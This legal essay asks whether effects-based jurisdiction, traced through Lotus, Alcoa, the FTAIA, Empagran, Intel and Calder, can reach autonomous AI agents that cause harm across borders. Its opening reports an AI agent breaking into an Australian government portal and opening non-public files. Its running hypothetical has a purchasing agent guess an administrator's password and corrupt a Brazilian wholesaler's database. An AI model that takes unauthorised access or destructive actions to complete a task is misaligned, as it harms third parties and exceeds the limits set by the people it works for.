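# Can effects-based jurisdiction reach autonomous AI agents acting across borders?

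## What is jurisdiction, and what does the effects test ask?

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website, and opened files that were not public, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Such cases raise a question of jurisdiction, which Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* describes as the legal authority of states to set and enforce rules about acts, whether or not those acts take place on their territory. States that want to regulate harm from abroad often use the effects test, which allows a state to apply its law to conduct in another country if that conduct has a substantial effect at home. Courts developed the test for companies that fixed prices abroad and later extended it to websites. It is unclear how well the test works for AI agents, because there may be no person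 who chose the country where the harm occurred.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as visiting sites, running code or buying things, with little human direction at each step. A developer builds the model, a deployer puts the agent to work, and a user gives it a task. One company may fill all three roles, but they are usually split among several parties, who often don't know each other.

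Suppose a dentist in Portugal asks a purchasing agent to find ten X-ray sensors at the best price and order them. A company in the United States developed the agent's underlying model. An Irish company sells the purchasing service and runs it on rented servers in Finland. The agent finds the lowest price at a wholesaler in Brazil but cannot see the stock level without an account. It guesses an administrator's password and corrupts the wholesaler's order database while exploring the system. Five countries are connected to the event, but the dentist never asked for a Brazilian supplier, and nobody at either company knew the wholesaler existed.

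### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Brazil would need three separate powers to do anything about this. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to apply its law to given conduct or persons. Brazil would need it to apply its rules on computer intrusion or compensation to what the American developer and the Irish deployer did. Adjudicative jurisdiction (American lawyers say "personal jurisdiction") is a court's power to hear a case against a given defendant. A court in São Paulo would need it to try the wholesaler's claim against a company that has no office in Brazil. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, and it normally stops at the state's own border. The court can seize the developer's bank account if it is in São Paulo, but if everything the developer owns is in California, Brazilian officials cannot go there and collect. The wholesaler then has to ask an American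 court for help, and that court will apply its own rules on whether to give any.

So the wholesaler could win the first argument and the second, hold a perfectly valid Brazilian judgment, and never see any money.

This three-way division appears in section 401 of the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, published in 2018. In a restatement, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars, sets out what it takes the existing law to be. Restatements are not binding, but judges rely on them. Federal courts, including the Supreme Court, relied on this one while it was still in draft, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Dodge completes work on Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*.

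The official comments to section 401, which the Japanese study group on the Fourth Restatement (2025) translated, give examples of each power existing without the others. A state can make it a crime for its nationals to buy sex from children anywhere in the world, but its police cannot arrest them in another country without that country's consent. A court can decide a civil case under foreign law even if its own state had no power to regulate the events. A state can also enforce a foreign judgment in a dispute that it could not have regulated or tried, and the Brazilian wholesaler would be counting on California to do this.

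Each power also has its own limits. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), who drafted the Restatement's chapters on jurisdiction, explain these limits in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*. Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they think themselves obliged to. They argue that it makes enforcement strictly territorial and requires a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever the state wants to regulate. For courts hearing civil cases, they find almost no international limit apart from immunities such as those of foreign governments. They base this on how states react when other states' courts claim jurisdiction aggressively. French courts will hear a case because the plaintiff is French, German courts because the defendant owns unrelated property in Germany, and American courts because someone handed the defendant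 the papers during a short visit. Other states decline to enforce the resulting judgments, but they do not protest that these practices break international law.

Ryngaert (2021) disagrees in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, arguing that a court that takes a case with no genuine connection to its country still projects state authority abroad and may thereby intervene unlawfully in another state's affairs. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for someone trying to collect damages, because on either view an overreaching court's judgment is likely to be hard to enforce in the country where the defendant keeps its money.

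When a state enforces a foreign judgment or refrains from applying its own law, it often does so out of comity. Comity is restraint or cooperation that a state shows out of respect for another state's laws and interests, without a legal duty to do so. In *International Comity in American Law*, Dodge (2015) counts comity among the principal foundations of American foreign relations law.

### When a state may apply its law

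The "genuine connection" that prescriptive jurisdiction requires usually takes one of a few recognised forms. The least controversial is territory, which lets a state regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders. The next is nationality, which lets a state regulate its own nationals wherever they act. The United States determines a company's nationality by where it incorporated, where it has its principal place of business, or both. In the dentist's case, nationality already gives the United States a basis for regulating the developer, wherever the agent acted. Ireland has the same basis for regulating the deployer if the company incorporated there.

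Some grounds for jurisdiction depend on who the victim is. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad against its security or a narrow set of its core interests. Standard examples are spying, counterfeiting its currency and killing its officials. The United States also claims jurisdiction over certain attacks on its nationals abroad, such as murder, hostage-taking and terrorism. Universal jurisdiction, which needs no link to the state, covers piracy, genocide and a few other grave offences. These grounds would be of little help to Brazil when the harm is a wholesaler's broken order database. Brazil would have to argue that part of the conduct took place in Brazil, or rely on effects.

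The Restatement doesn't define how strong the connection must be, which Ryngaert regrets because some territorial links look too weak to count. Ryngaert's example is a payment between foreigners that is connected to the United States only because American banks clear the dollars. The Finnish servers in the dentist's case raise a similar doubt. Finland can plainly regulate a data centre on its own soil, but it would have a much weaker claim to regulate everything an Irish company's agent does from rented machines there.

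Several states can often claim jurisdiction on these grounds at once, and international law does not prohibit the overlap. In the dentist's case, the American claim over the developer would not displace a Brazilian one.

### The *Lotus* case

Much of the argument about how far a state's law may reach goes back to a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons. A Turkish court tried him and the Turkish captain for manslaughter, and sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner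 of the International Court of Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to show a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. The judges divided equally, and in September 1927 the president's casting vote decided the case in Turkey's favor.

Supporters of broad jurisdiction quote the Court's general reasoning. The majority wrote that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed" and that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their laws to people and acts abroad. But in the same passage it said that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule allowing it. Turkey could jail Demons because his ship had docked in Constantinople. If the *Lotus* had turned back to France, the Court's reasoning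 about Turkish law would have been the same, but Turkey could not have arrested him.

The Court also relied on a narrower ground that bears on effects. It treated a ship on the high seas like territory of the state whose flag it flies. The negligence happened on the French ship and the deaths on the Turkish one, and manslaughter required both. The majority observed that the courts of many countries treat an offence as committed at home "if one of the constituent elements of the offence, and more especially its effects," occurred there. France and Turkey could therefore each prosecute the whole incident.

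France argued that the offence could not belong to the place where the deaths happened, because nobody on the *Lotus* meant to kill anyone and so no guilty intent was directed at that place. The majority remarked that the law punishes manslaughter more for its effects than for the offender's state of mind. It declined to rule on the point as a matter of Turkish criminal law, and said only that it had found no international rule requiring states to interpret the offence as France did. This gives some help to a state facing harm that no human intended, but the help is limited because the Turkish court could still judge the negligence of an officer on the bridge.

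Critics cite *Lotus* as an example of where broad jurisdiction leads. Judge Loder, in dissent, objected to the idea that under international law "every door is open" until a treaty or settled custom closes it. States later reversed the result for collisions through treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, which reserve such prosecutions to the flag state of the accused officer's ship or the state of the officer's nationality. According to the Restatement, practice has also moved away from *Lotus* on prescription. In its view, a state now needs a genuine connection to what it regulates and can no longer rely on the absence of a prohibition.

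Serdy (2026), writing for the centenary of the collision, thinks that much of this criticism is misdirected. Most of it targets the broad principle that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. One can reject that principle and still accept the narrower rule that a state may prosecute when an element of the offence occurred aboard its ship. Serdy points to the *Enrica Lexie* arbitration of 2020, which concerned two Indian fishermen whom Italian military guards on a merchant ship had mistaken for pirates and shot dead off the Indian coast. The tribunal found that India had jurisdiction alongside Italy, because the collision treaties did not cover a shooting. Serdy seems right. The narrow rule is also safer for a state to invoke against a foreign AI company, because it does not depend on a theory of state freedom that most international lawyers now reject.

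### Part of the act, or only its consequences

Lawyers call the narrow rule objective territoriality. It covers a crime that begins in one state and is completed in another. If someone fires a rifle across a border and kills a person in the next country, that country can say that part of the crime happened on its soil. Pure effects jurisdiction goes further and covers conduct that takes place entirely abroad but has consequences at home, as when manufacturers meet abroad and agree to raise their prices, and buyers at home pay more as a result.

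The boundary between the two is unclear, partly because *Lotus* counted "effects" among the elements of an offence. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, notes that effects can be classified under territory or separately. But Gerber argues in *Beyond Balancing* that jurisdiction over foreign conduct because of its local effects is incompatible with the premises of the traditional territorial view.

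A computer intrusion may fall on the territorial side of this line. Many legal systems define the offence as gaining access to a machine without permission, and there is a good argument that the access happens where the machine is. If the Brazilian wholesaler's database is on a computer in São Paulo, then guessing the password and altering the records arguably happen in Brazil, even though the agent's software was running in Finland. This assumes that a court will treat the agent's actions as the conduct of one of the companies, which is a separate difficulty. The argument is weaker if the database is on a cloud provider's servers in Chile, because the access then took place in Chile and Brazil may have only the wholesaler's losses to rely on. Brazil may be in the same position if the agent never enters any Brazilian system and instead posts something false on a foreign website that costs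 the wholesaler its customers.

The Restatement (Fourth) covers territory and effects in separate sections, which H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an open casebook, sets side by side. Under section 408, on territory, international law "recognizes a state's jurisdiction to prescribe law with respect to ...". Section 409, on effects, uses the same wording but applies it to "conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory".

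Section 409 is the effects test in its barest form and requires only conduct that has a substantial effect inside the state. The text does not require that anyone intended the effect, foresaw it, or knew which country it would occur in. The 1987 edition, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, covered conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect. Intention was therefore an alternative to an actual effect, so a failed plot could also count. Particular laws can be stricter than this international minimum, and some American statutes apply only where the effect was foreseeable as well as substantial.

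The requirement that an effect be "substantial" may be a bigger problem for the wholesaler than the lack of intent. A corrupted database is a real loss to a small firm, but it is not obviously a substantial effect within Brazil. Section 408 does not require a substantial effect, so a Brazilian lawyer would want to argue first that the break-in itself happened in São Paulo.

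## How did antitrust law build the effects test?

Antitrust law forbids companies to fix prices, share out markets or abuse market power. Courts applying it were arguing about what kind of effect is enough for jurisdiction long before anyone drafted section 409. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, covers trade with foreign nations but doesn't specify whether it applies when companies act abroad. In *American Banana v. United Fruit* (1909), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply to conduct in foreign countries. On that reading, members of a cartel (competitors who agree not to compete) could agree abroad to charge American buyers more without violating the Act.

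### *Alcoa* (1945)

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, changed this in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. Part of the case concerned the Alliance, a Swiss company that aluminum producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada had set up in 1931 to limit how much metal each made. The Canadian producer, Aluminum Limited, shared many shareholders with the American company Alcoa, but the court found that Alcoa itself had not joined. The court therefore had to decide whether American law covered foreign companies that had agreed abroad to restrict production abroad.

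The original agreement gave each member a quota and did not count sales to the United States. In 1936 the members replaced it with a system of royalties. A member that produced more than its free quota had to pay a royalty, which the Alliance divided among all the members. The members also agreed to count aluminum sent to the United States toward the quotas.

Judge Learned Hand thought it settled law that a state may hold foreigners liable for conduct abroad that has harmful consequences at home, but he did not think Congress had used this power fully. Almost any limit on supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States, and punishing every such limit would cause trouble with other countries. He therefore excluded agreements that affected American imports without being meant to. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Sherman Act did not cover agreements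 that were meant to affect imports but failed to. That left agreements that were meant to affect imports and did.

The government had little evidence of an actual effect. Imports had averaged about 15 million pounds a year before the 1936 agreement and about 33 million after it. American production had grown even faster, so imports fell from 15.6 to 12.6 percent of the domestic figure. Hand drew no conclusion from either change. He held that once the government had proved intent, Limited had to prove that the agreement had *not* affected imports, partly because Limited had better access to the facts. Limited lost because it had not proved this. Intent was therefore a condition of liability, and once the government proved it, the government did not have to prove harm.

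In earlier cases the foreign defendants had sent people into the United States to carry out part of the plan. Hand thought this made no difference, because an agent is "merely an animate means of executing his principal's purposes" and is no different for this purpose from an inanimate one. He added that "only human agents can import and sell ingot." The second remark is out of date. The first might help a state that wants to treat an AI agent as a company's instrument, but Hand assumed that the principal had a purpose for the instrument to carry out. The Brazilian wholesaler would fail on intent under *Alcoa*'s rule, since nobody at either company meant to affect anything in Brazil.

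Other American courts followed *Alcoa* enthusiastically, but foreign governments resented it, and some responded by passing laws against cooperating with American antitrust proceedings (Çorlu 2021, *Extraterritorial Application of EU Competition Law*). In *Timberlane* (1976) and later cases, some American courts began to weigh foreign interests before applying the Sherman Act. They also disagreed about how large or direct an effect had to be.

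### The 1982 Act

Congress passed the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act in 1982 as part of a package to encourage American exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FTAIA Limits Availability of U.S. Courts to Foreign Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2005). *Antitrust and International Commerce* adds that Congress also wanted a uniform test. The Act, now section 6a of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024), excludes foreign trade from the Sherman Act and then brings some of it back under that law.

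Suppose three Korean companies secretly fix the price of a solvent. If they sell it to buyers in the United States, the sales are import trade, which the exclusion does not cover, so the older case law applies. As the Supreme Court restated that law in *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Sherman Act applies to foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, some substantial effect in the United States. Intent therefore still matters in import cases.

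Now suppose the Korean companies sell the solvent only to a paint factory in Vietnam. This is trade between foreign countries, so the Sherman Act does not apply unless the price-fixing has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce inside the United States, on American imports, or on an American exporter's business. If the factory exports a little paint to Oregon, a trivial rise in the price of paint there would not be "substantial." "Reasonably foreseeable" replaces *Alcoa*'s intent requirement with an objective standard. It is met if a sensible company in their position would have expected Americans to pay more, even if the Korean companies neither wanted this nor thought about it. "Direct" refers to the causal chain from the agreement in Korea to the paint shop in Oregon, and courts have had great trouble with it.

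An effect that passes all three tests must also give rise to a claim under the Sherman Act. If the only American victims are exporters, the Act applies only to injury to their export business in the United States.

Replacing intent with foreseeability makes the test much easier to use against a company whose product does something nobody asked for. But it leaves open whether harm must be foreseeable in the country claiming jurisdiction or only somewhere. Courts rarely had to decide this in cartel cases, because a cartel generally knows where its customers are.

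### What counts as "direct"

American appeals courts disagree about what "direct" means. In *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that an effect is direct only if it is an immediate consequence of the defendant's conduct. It borrowed this definition from case law on suing foreign governments, where the statute requires a "direct" effect but not a "substantial" or "reasonably foreseeable" one.

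The Seventh Circuit rejected that reading in *Minn-Chem, Incorporated, et al v. Agrium Incorporated, et al* (2012), a case about potash, a fertilizer ingredient. American buyers alleged that foreign producers had held back supply and pushed up prices in big markets such as China, and that those prices then served as benchmarks for sales in the United States. The court adopted the Justice Department's view that "direct" means only "a reasonably proximate causal nexus". According to *Practical Implications of 7th Circuit's Recent Minn-Chem Decision*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, the court's main reason was that Congress meant the three adjectives to be read together as one phrase. If "direct" already meant "immediate", requiring the effect to be foreseeable would add little, since people can usually foresee the immediate consequences of their acts.

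The potash buyers won at this stage, and the case shows how much depends on which definition of "direct" a court uses. A price agreed in China had to influence a separate negotiation in the United States before any American paid more, so the effect is hard to call immediate. Çorlu proposes a stricter rule that would treat an effect as indirect whenever it works through a reference price in this way. The producer Mosaic petitioned the Supreme Court to choose between the two definitions, but the Court never ruled on the point in that case.

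In *Minn-Chem*, the Seventh Circuit also held that the 1982 Act's requirements go to the merits, meaning that they determine whether the Sherman Act covers the conduct at all. The court had earlier treated them as limits on its own power to hear a case. Under the new reading, the effects test is a matter of prescriptive jurisdiction. As a result, a defendant can lose the argument by failing to raise it, whereas a judge must dismiss a case that the court has no power to hear even if nobody objects.

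### Whose injury counts: *Empagran* (2004)

The requirement that the effect "gives rise to a claim" seemed a formality until the vitamin cartel. Hoffmann-La Roche, Rhône-Poulenc, BASF, Daiichi and others had fixed the prices of bulk vitamins around the world. The cartel affected more than $5 billion of trade, according to *National Courts, Global Cartels* (Buxbaum 2004). American criminal fines alone came to nearly $1 billion, of which Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million (CCBJ, *Supreme Court Determines Extraterritorial Reach Of U.S. Antitrust Laws*).

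Buyers in the United States could easily sue because they had overpaid in the American market. Foreign distributors who had bought vitamins in Australia, Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine also wanted to sue in the United States, because American antitrust law awards successful plaintiffs three times their losses.

The foreign buyers relied on the word "a" in the Act's requirement that the domestic effect give rise to "a claim". The cartel had raised prices in the United States, which plainly gave American buyers a claim. The foreign buyers argued that this satisfied the requirement, so anyone the cartel had overcharged could sue. One appeals court had rejected a similar argument from a Norwegian oil company that had overpaid for heavy-lift barges in the North Sea, but the court in the vitamin case accepted the buyers' argument.

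The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran*. It held that plaintiffs cannot sue under the Sherman Act if their claim rests only on harm abroad that is independent of the harm in the United States. Justice Breyer's opinion relied on the principle that courts should read ambiguous statutes to avoid "unreasonable interference with the sovereign authority of other nations". He thought it reasonable to apply American law to foreign conduct that injures people in America, even when this interferes with another country's policy. He saw no good reason to apply it on behalf of people injured by the same conduct in Canada or Japan, since those countries can decide for themselves how to protect their customers.

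Seven foreign governments had filed briefs against the foreign buyers. They objected to the triple damages, which would draw their own citizens into American courts and upset the balance they had struck between punishing cartels and compensating victims. None of them defended price-fixing. The American government also opposed the buyers, because it offers leniency to cartel members who confess, and few would come forward if confessing exposed them to triple damages from buyers all over the world.

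The Court had only assumed that the foreign harm was independent, so it sent the case back. The distributors then argued that the two harms were linked. Vitamins are easy to ship, so if the American price had stayed low, traders would have bought vitamins in the United States and resold them abroad, and the cartel would have collapsed everywhere. In 2005 the appeals court found this plausible but not enough. Under the distributors' theory, the high American price was a but-for cause of the foreign overcharges, meaning they would not have happened without it. The Act required a proximate cause, one close enough to the injury to justify holding someone liable for it.

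*Empagran* has had serious critics. Economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, warned the Court that a global cartel that pays damages in only some countries can keep its profits from the others and still profit overall. Ralf Michaels, whose objections Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) calls devastating, points out that the opinion refers to protecting Canadian, British and Japanese customers, when the plaintiffs came from poorer countries without effective antitrust remedies. The companies that benefited were from rich countries. This criticism is convincing for Ecuador and Panama, but less so for Australia, which had itself taken action against the cartel. As a middle way, Buxbaum suggests that American courts hold back only if another country has a real competing interest, and that they distinguish countries that prosecute cartels from those that don't.

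Under a law worded the same way, the rule would also matter for harm caused by an AI agent. If one agent damaged databases at firms in Ohio and São Paulo during the same task, the Brazilian firm could not rely on the Ohio firm's claim to support its own.

### Components that pass through foreign hands

In *Empagran* the foreign buyers had no connection with the American market except through world prices. *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp* (2014), a Seventh Circuit case, was harder because many of the goods ended up in the United States. Asian manufacturers had fixed the price of LCD panels, which Motorola used in its phones. Of the panels that Motorola and its foreign subsidiaries bought, Motorola bought about 1 percent in the United States. The subsidiaries bought the rest and built them into phones. Phones containing 42 percent of the panels went to Motorola in the United States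 for resale, and phones containing the other 57 percent went to customers abroad.

American antitrust law clearly covered the 1 percent of panels bought in the United States, and clearly did not cover the 57 percent that never reached the American market. The dispute was over the other 42 percent, which were bought abroad but did reach that market. In March 2014 the Seventh Circuit ruled that any effect on American commerce was too remote, but it later withdrew that opinion and heard the case again. Its final opinion accepted that the effect "might well be direct", as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Antitrust Claims Based on Foreign Purchases*. The claim still failed because it did not arise from the effect on the American market.

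The subsidiaries had paid the inflated price abroad, under foreign law, and Motorola had to accept the consequences of choosing to set up foreign companies. Motorola in the United States may have paid too much for the finished phones, but it had bought them from its subsidiaries, not from the cartel. Federal antitrust law generally lets only the first buyer of a price-fixed product claim damages, and the first buyers were the foreign subsidiaries. One objection, made in a commentary in Competition Policy International, is that this reasoning treats antitrust law as if it were a private dispute between businesses rather than a matter of public policy.

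In *Extraterritoriality and Input Cartels* (2014), the antitrust scholar Eleanor Fox had attacked the court's earlier opinion. She argued that the panel makers knew they were making parts for Motorola phones, so their agreement was "like a bullet straight through to the phone buyer's purse." Fox has a point about causation, and the final opinion largely conceded it. The remaining obstacle was a rule about who may collect damages. That rule did not stop the government, and the Justice Department had already won a criminal conviction of AU Optronics for its part in the cartel. Private victims, though, could not recover for harm in the United States if another company had suffered the direct loss.

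### Europe's detour

The European Union came to the effects test much later. Its competition rules are in two treaty articles, one on anticompetitive agreements and one on abuse of a dominant market position. The European Commission enforces them, the General Court hears appeals, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling after an independent adviser called an advocate general gives an opinion. Huizing (2021) shows in *Parallel enforcement of international cartels* that the Commission was relying on effects as early as 1964, and that a series of advocates general urged the Court to do the same. But the Court kept finding other ways to reach foreign companies. In a 1972 case about dyes, for example, it treated the European subsidiaries' conduct as that of their foreign parents.

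The Court could not rely on subsidiaries in *Wood Pulp* (1988), because some of the foreign producers who had fixed prices for European buyers had none in Europe. It instead distinguished between forming a cartel agreement and implementing it. The Court held that the place of implementation is decisive, since otherwise a cartel could escape the law by holding its meetings abroad. These producers had implemented their agreement in Europe by selling pulp there at the agreed prices. The Court could therefore say that it was applying European law to conduct in Europe, and it did not have to decide whether effects alone were enough for jurisdiction.

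The implementation test works well when there is a sale. It is much less useful against producers who agree *not* to sell to Europe, because it is hard to identify a place in Europe where they carry out the boycott. The test is also difficult to apply to components. In *InnoLux* (2015), a case about the LCD cartel, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to basè the fine partly on panels that InnoLux's own subsidiaries had built into televisions and computer screens outside Europe and then sold in Europe. The Court reasoned that some members' direct sales of panels had already brought the cartel under EU law, and that the fine should reflect the full size of the infringement. Motorola's claim for damages had failed because of a similar corporate structure.

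The General Court had meanwhile gone further in *Gencor* (1999). Gencor, a South African company, wanted to combine its platinum business with that of Lonrho. The Commission blocked the deal because Europe was the world's third-largest market for platinum and stood to pay more for it. The General Court upheld the decision partly because Lonrho had sales offices in Europe. But it also held that international law permits the EU to act against a planned merger that can be expected to have "an immediate and substantial effect" there. In this standard, known as the qualified effects test, "immediate" plays roughly the same role as "direct" in the American test, though American courts have not settled what "direct" means. The test suits mergers because the authorities have to judge them before they have had any effect.

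### *Intel* (2017)

The Court of Justice finally accepted the qualified effects test in a case involving Intel, which dominated the market for computer chips. Intel's only serious rival, AMD, had developed a better chip. The Commission found that Intel had given rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their chips from it, and had paid some of them to delay or cancel computers containing AMD's chip. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, then a record.

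Most of this had obvious links to Europe, but Intel's dealings with Lenovo did not. Intel and AMD were both American, and Lenovo was Chinese. Lenovo took delivery of the chips in China, built them into notebooks there, and sold the notebooks around the world. The deals concerned only a few thousand computers, and it was unclear how many of those would have gone to Europe. Intel argued that EU law could not cover an arrangement between companies in California and Beijing.

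Advocate General Wahl wanted the Court to adopt the qualified effects test and apply it strictly. He reasoned that almost anything in a global economy has some effect in Europe, so the Commission should have to show that the Lenovo agreements themselves could immediately weaken competition there. He considered the Commission's case "hypothetical, speculative and unsubstantiated".

The Court adopted the test but did not follow him on how to apply it. For foreseeability, it was enough to consider the "probable effects" of the conduct on competition. The conduct had, or at least could have, an immediate effect because the agreements belonged to an "overall strategy" to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD chips off every market, including Europe's. The Court found the effect substantial by looking at Intel's behavior as a whole. Examining each deal separately would lead to an "artificial fragmentation"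 of a single campaign and might let parts of it escape EU law. Competition Bulletin's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* describes this last step as the most interesting, since the Lenovo agreements on their own would have had a negligible effect.

Fox (2019), in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, Antitrust, and the EU Intel Case*, argues that the Court was not really applying the qualified effects test, because no one had found as a fact that the Lenovo agreements would have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. Fox thinks the Court instead applied an unannounced third test, under which EU law covers conduct abroad if it is an integral part of a strategy that EU law already covers. Although Fox thinks Wahl had the better reading of the existing test, Fox supports the new one because large companies plan globally, and a regulator allowed to look only at its own piece of the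 plan will miss how the pieces work together. Fox also presents the opposing argument that extending jurisdiction over dominant companies is risky because their treatment is where American and European antitrust law differ most.

Other commentators criticize the Court's version of the test. Huizing finds it surprisingly lenient and regrets that the Court, after decades of avoiding the subject, still did not say where the limits are. Çorlu complains that the Court never considered the interests of China or the United States. American courts are at least restrained by *Empagran*, and Çorlu calls the Court's approach more aggressive than the American practice that people used to denounce as legal imperialism.

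Fox's description of the judgment seems correct, and it makes the judgment narrower than it first appears. The Court could ignore the weak link between Lenovo and Europe because Intel's managers had planned the Lenovo deals as part of an "overall strategy". A regulator could still describe everything an AI agent does during one task as a single course of conduct, but *Intel* is not clear authority for that if no person at the company planned the separate steps.

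The ruling on jurisdiction still stands, although much of the original case against Intel has been overturned. In 2017 the Court of Justice also sent the dispute over the rebates back to the General Court, which in 2022 annulled that part of the Commission's decision and the entire fine. The General Court left in place the finding that Intel had paid computer makers to hold back AMD products. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of about €376 million for those payments, and in 2025 the General Court upheld the decision but cut the fine to about €237 million. The findings that still stand include the payments to Lenovo, the part of the case with the weakest link to Europe. The Court of Justice has not said much more about the effects test, and Çorlu notes that it passed up a chance to do so in an appeal by the Japanese cable maker Furukawa Electric.

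### Why the test did not spread to every American law

In the United States, the effects test used against cartels often does not carry over to fraud, trademark infringement or unsafe products. American courts apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, reading a federal statute as applying only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The Sherman Act is an exception, because the Supreme Court did not apply the presumption to it in *Hartford Fire* and the 1982 Act expressly sets out an effects test.

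Securities law shows what can happen when a statute lacks such words. For decades, lower courts had let investors sue over frauds with a foreign element if enough of the conduct or enough of the effects occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court ended this in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and lost money when it wrote down the value of a mortgage business in Florida. They sued in New York, alleging that managers in Florida had falsified the figures. The Court found nothing in the main antifraud provision to suggest it applied abroad. As *Private Litigation as a Foreign Relations Problem* explains, the securities laws regulate the sale of securities, not fraud in general, so the sale had to take place in the United States or involve shares listed on an American exchange. Harm to American investors was no longer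 enough by itself. A month later Congress passed a provision meant to bring back the conduct and effects tests, but only for cases brought by the government.

*Morrison* also set out a test for cases that have some connection with the United States, as most cross-border cases do. The court should identify the "focus" of the statute and check whether the events relevant to that focus happened in the country, so much depends on how the judges describe the focus. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court held that private plaintiffs using the federal racketeering statute must prove an injury in the United States, because injury was the focus of the provision. This comes fairly close to an effects test, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* (2023) shows that the Court soon took a harder line. In *Abitron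 v. Hetronic* (2023), it held five to four that trademark law requires relevant *conduct* in the United States. Confusion among American customers is not enough if the infringing use took place abroad.

Courts apply criminal statutes abroad more readily. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a fraud committed abroad against the American government, although the statute did not mention foreign conduct. Clopton (2011) finds that appeals courts routinely cite *Bowman* to apply other criminal statutes abroad. Whether a civil or regulatory statute applies abroad, however, depends on its wording. If Congress passed a law on harm caused by AI agents and did not say whether it covered foreign companies acting abroad, the effects test would probably not extend the law to them.

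## When does conduct on the internet count as aimed at a country?

Unlike a cartel, a person who puts up a web page may have no idea who will read it, and people in almost every country can. If harm within a country were always enough to give it jurisdiction, a restaurant critic in Ghana would have to obey the defamation, privacy and trademark laws of nearly two hundred countries. Requiring a "substantial" effect removes only the trivial cases. A false article that ruins a surgeon's career has a substantial effect in the country where the surgeon works, however little the writer thought about that country.

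Most courts look for targeting, which means directing conduct at a country's people or market rather than merely being reachable from there. American cases on targeting usually concern adjudicative jurisdiction, the court's power to hear a case. If the defendant objects and the judge finds no targeting, the case ends, even if local law plainly covers what happened. In European privacy law, targeting helps determine whether the law itself applies.

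### *Calder v. Jones* (1984)

The American rules come from the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to deprive anyone of property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has long held that a state's courts can hear a case against an outsider only if the outsider has "minimum contacts" with the state. Courts in the states where a company is incorporated or headquartered can hear any claim against it. Elsewhere, the claim has to arise from or relate to something the company did in the state or toward it. Federal courts usually apply the same limits as the courts of the state they sit in, and foreign companies can rely on those limits just as companies from other states can.

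In *Calder v. Jones*, the actress Shirley Jones sued in California over a *National Enquirer* story alleging that she drank too heavily to do her job. The reporter and the editor, who lived in Florida, compared themselves to a Florida welder who works on a boiler that later explodes in California and has no control over where the manufacturer sells it. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison. The two had written about a Californian's life in California, knowing the story could damage her career there, for a paper that sold more copies in California than in any other state. Jones was therefore accusing them of more than "mere untargeted negligence".

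Lower courts turned this into a three-part test. As the Ninth Circuit states it in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), the defendant must have committed an intentional act, expressly aimed it at the state, and caused harm that the defendant knew the plaintiff would suffer there. American lawyers call this the *Calder* effects test, but it is much stricter than the effects test in section 409 of the Restatement. Even catastrophic harm in California does not satisfy *Calder* if the defendant did not expressly aim the act at the state.

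On the same day, the Court decided *Keeton v. Hustler*. A New Yorker had sued *Hustler* magazine for libel in New Hampshire, which accounted for less than 1 percent of the magazine's American circulation. The Court allowed the case because *Hustler* regularly sold copies there. A state's courts can therefore also hear claims against a company that does steady business in the state, even if the company has no special interest in it. In most of the later internet cases, the parties argue about which of these two cases the website's conduct more closely resembles.

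### The rise and decline of *Zippo*

In 1997 a federal trial court in Pennsylvania proposed a sliding scale for deciding when a state's courts could hear cases against the owner of a website. Zippo, the maker of cigarette lighters, had sued Zippo Dot Com, a Californian news service with about 3,000 subscribers in Pennsylvania. Under the scale, courts could hear cases against businesses that made contracts with people in the state over the internet, but not against "passive" sites that only displayed information. For sites in between, the answer depended on how interactive and commercial they were. The news service had sold subscriptions to Pennsylvanians, so the court held that it could hear the case.

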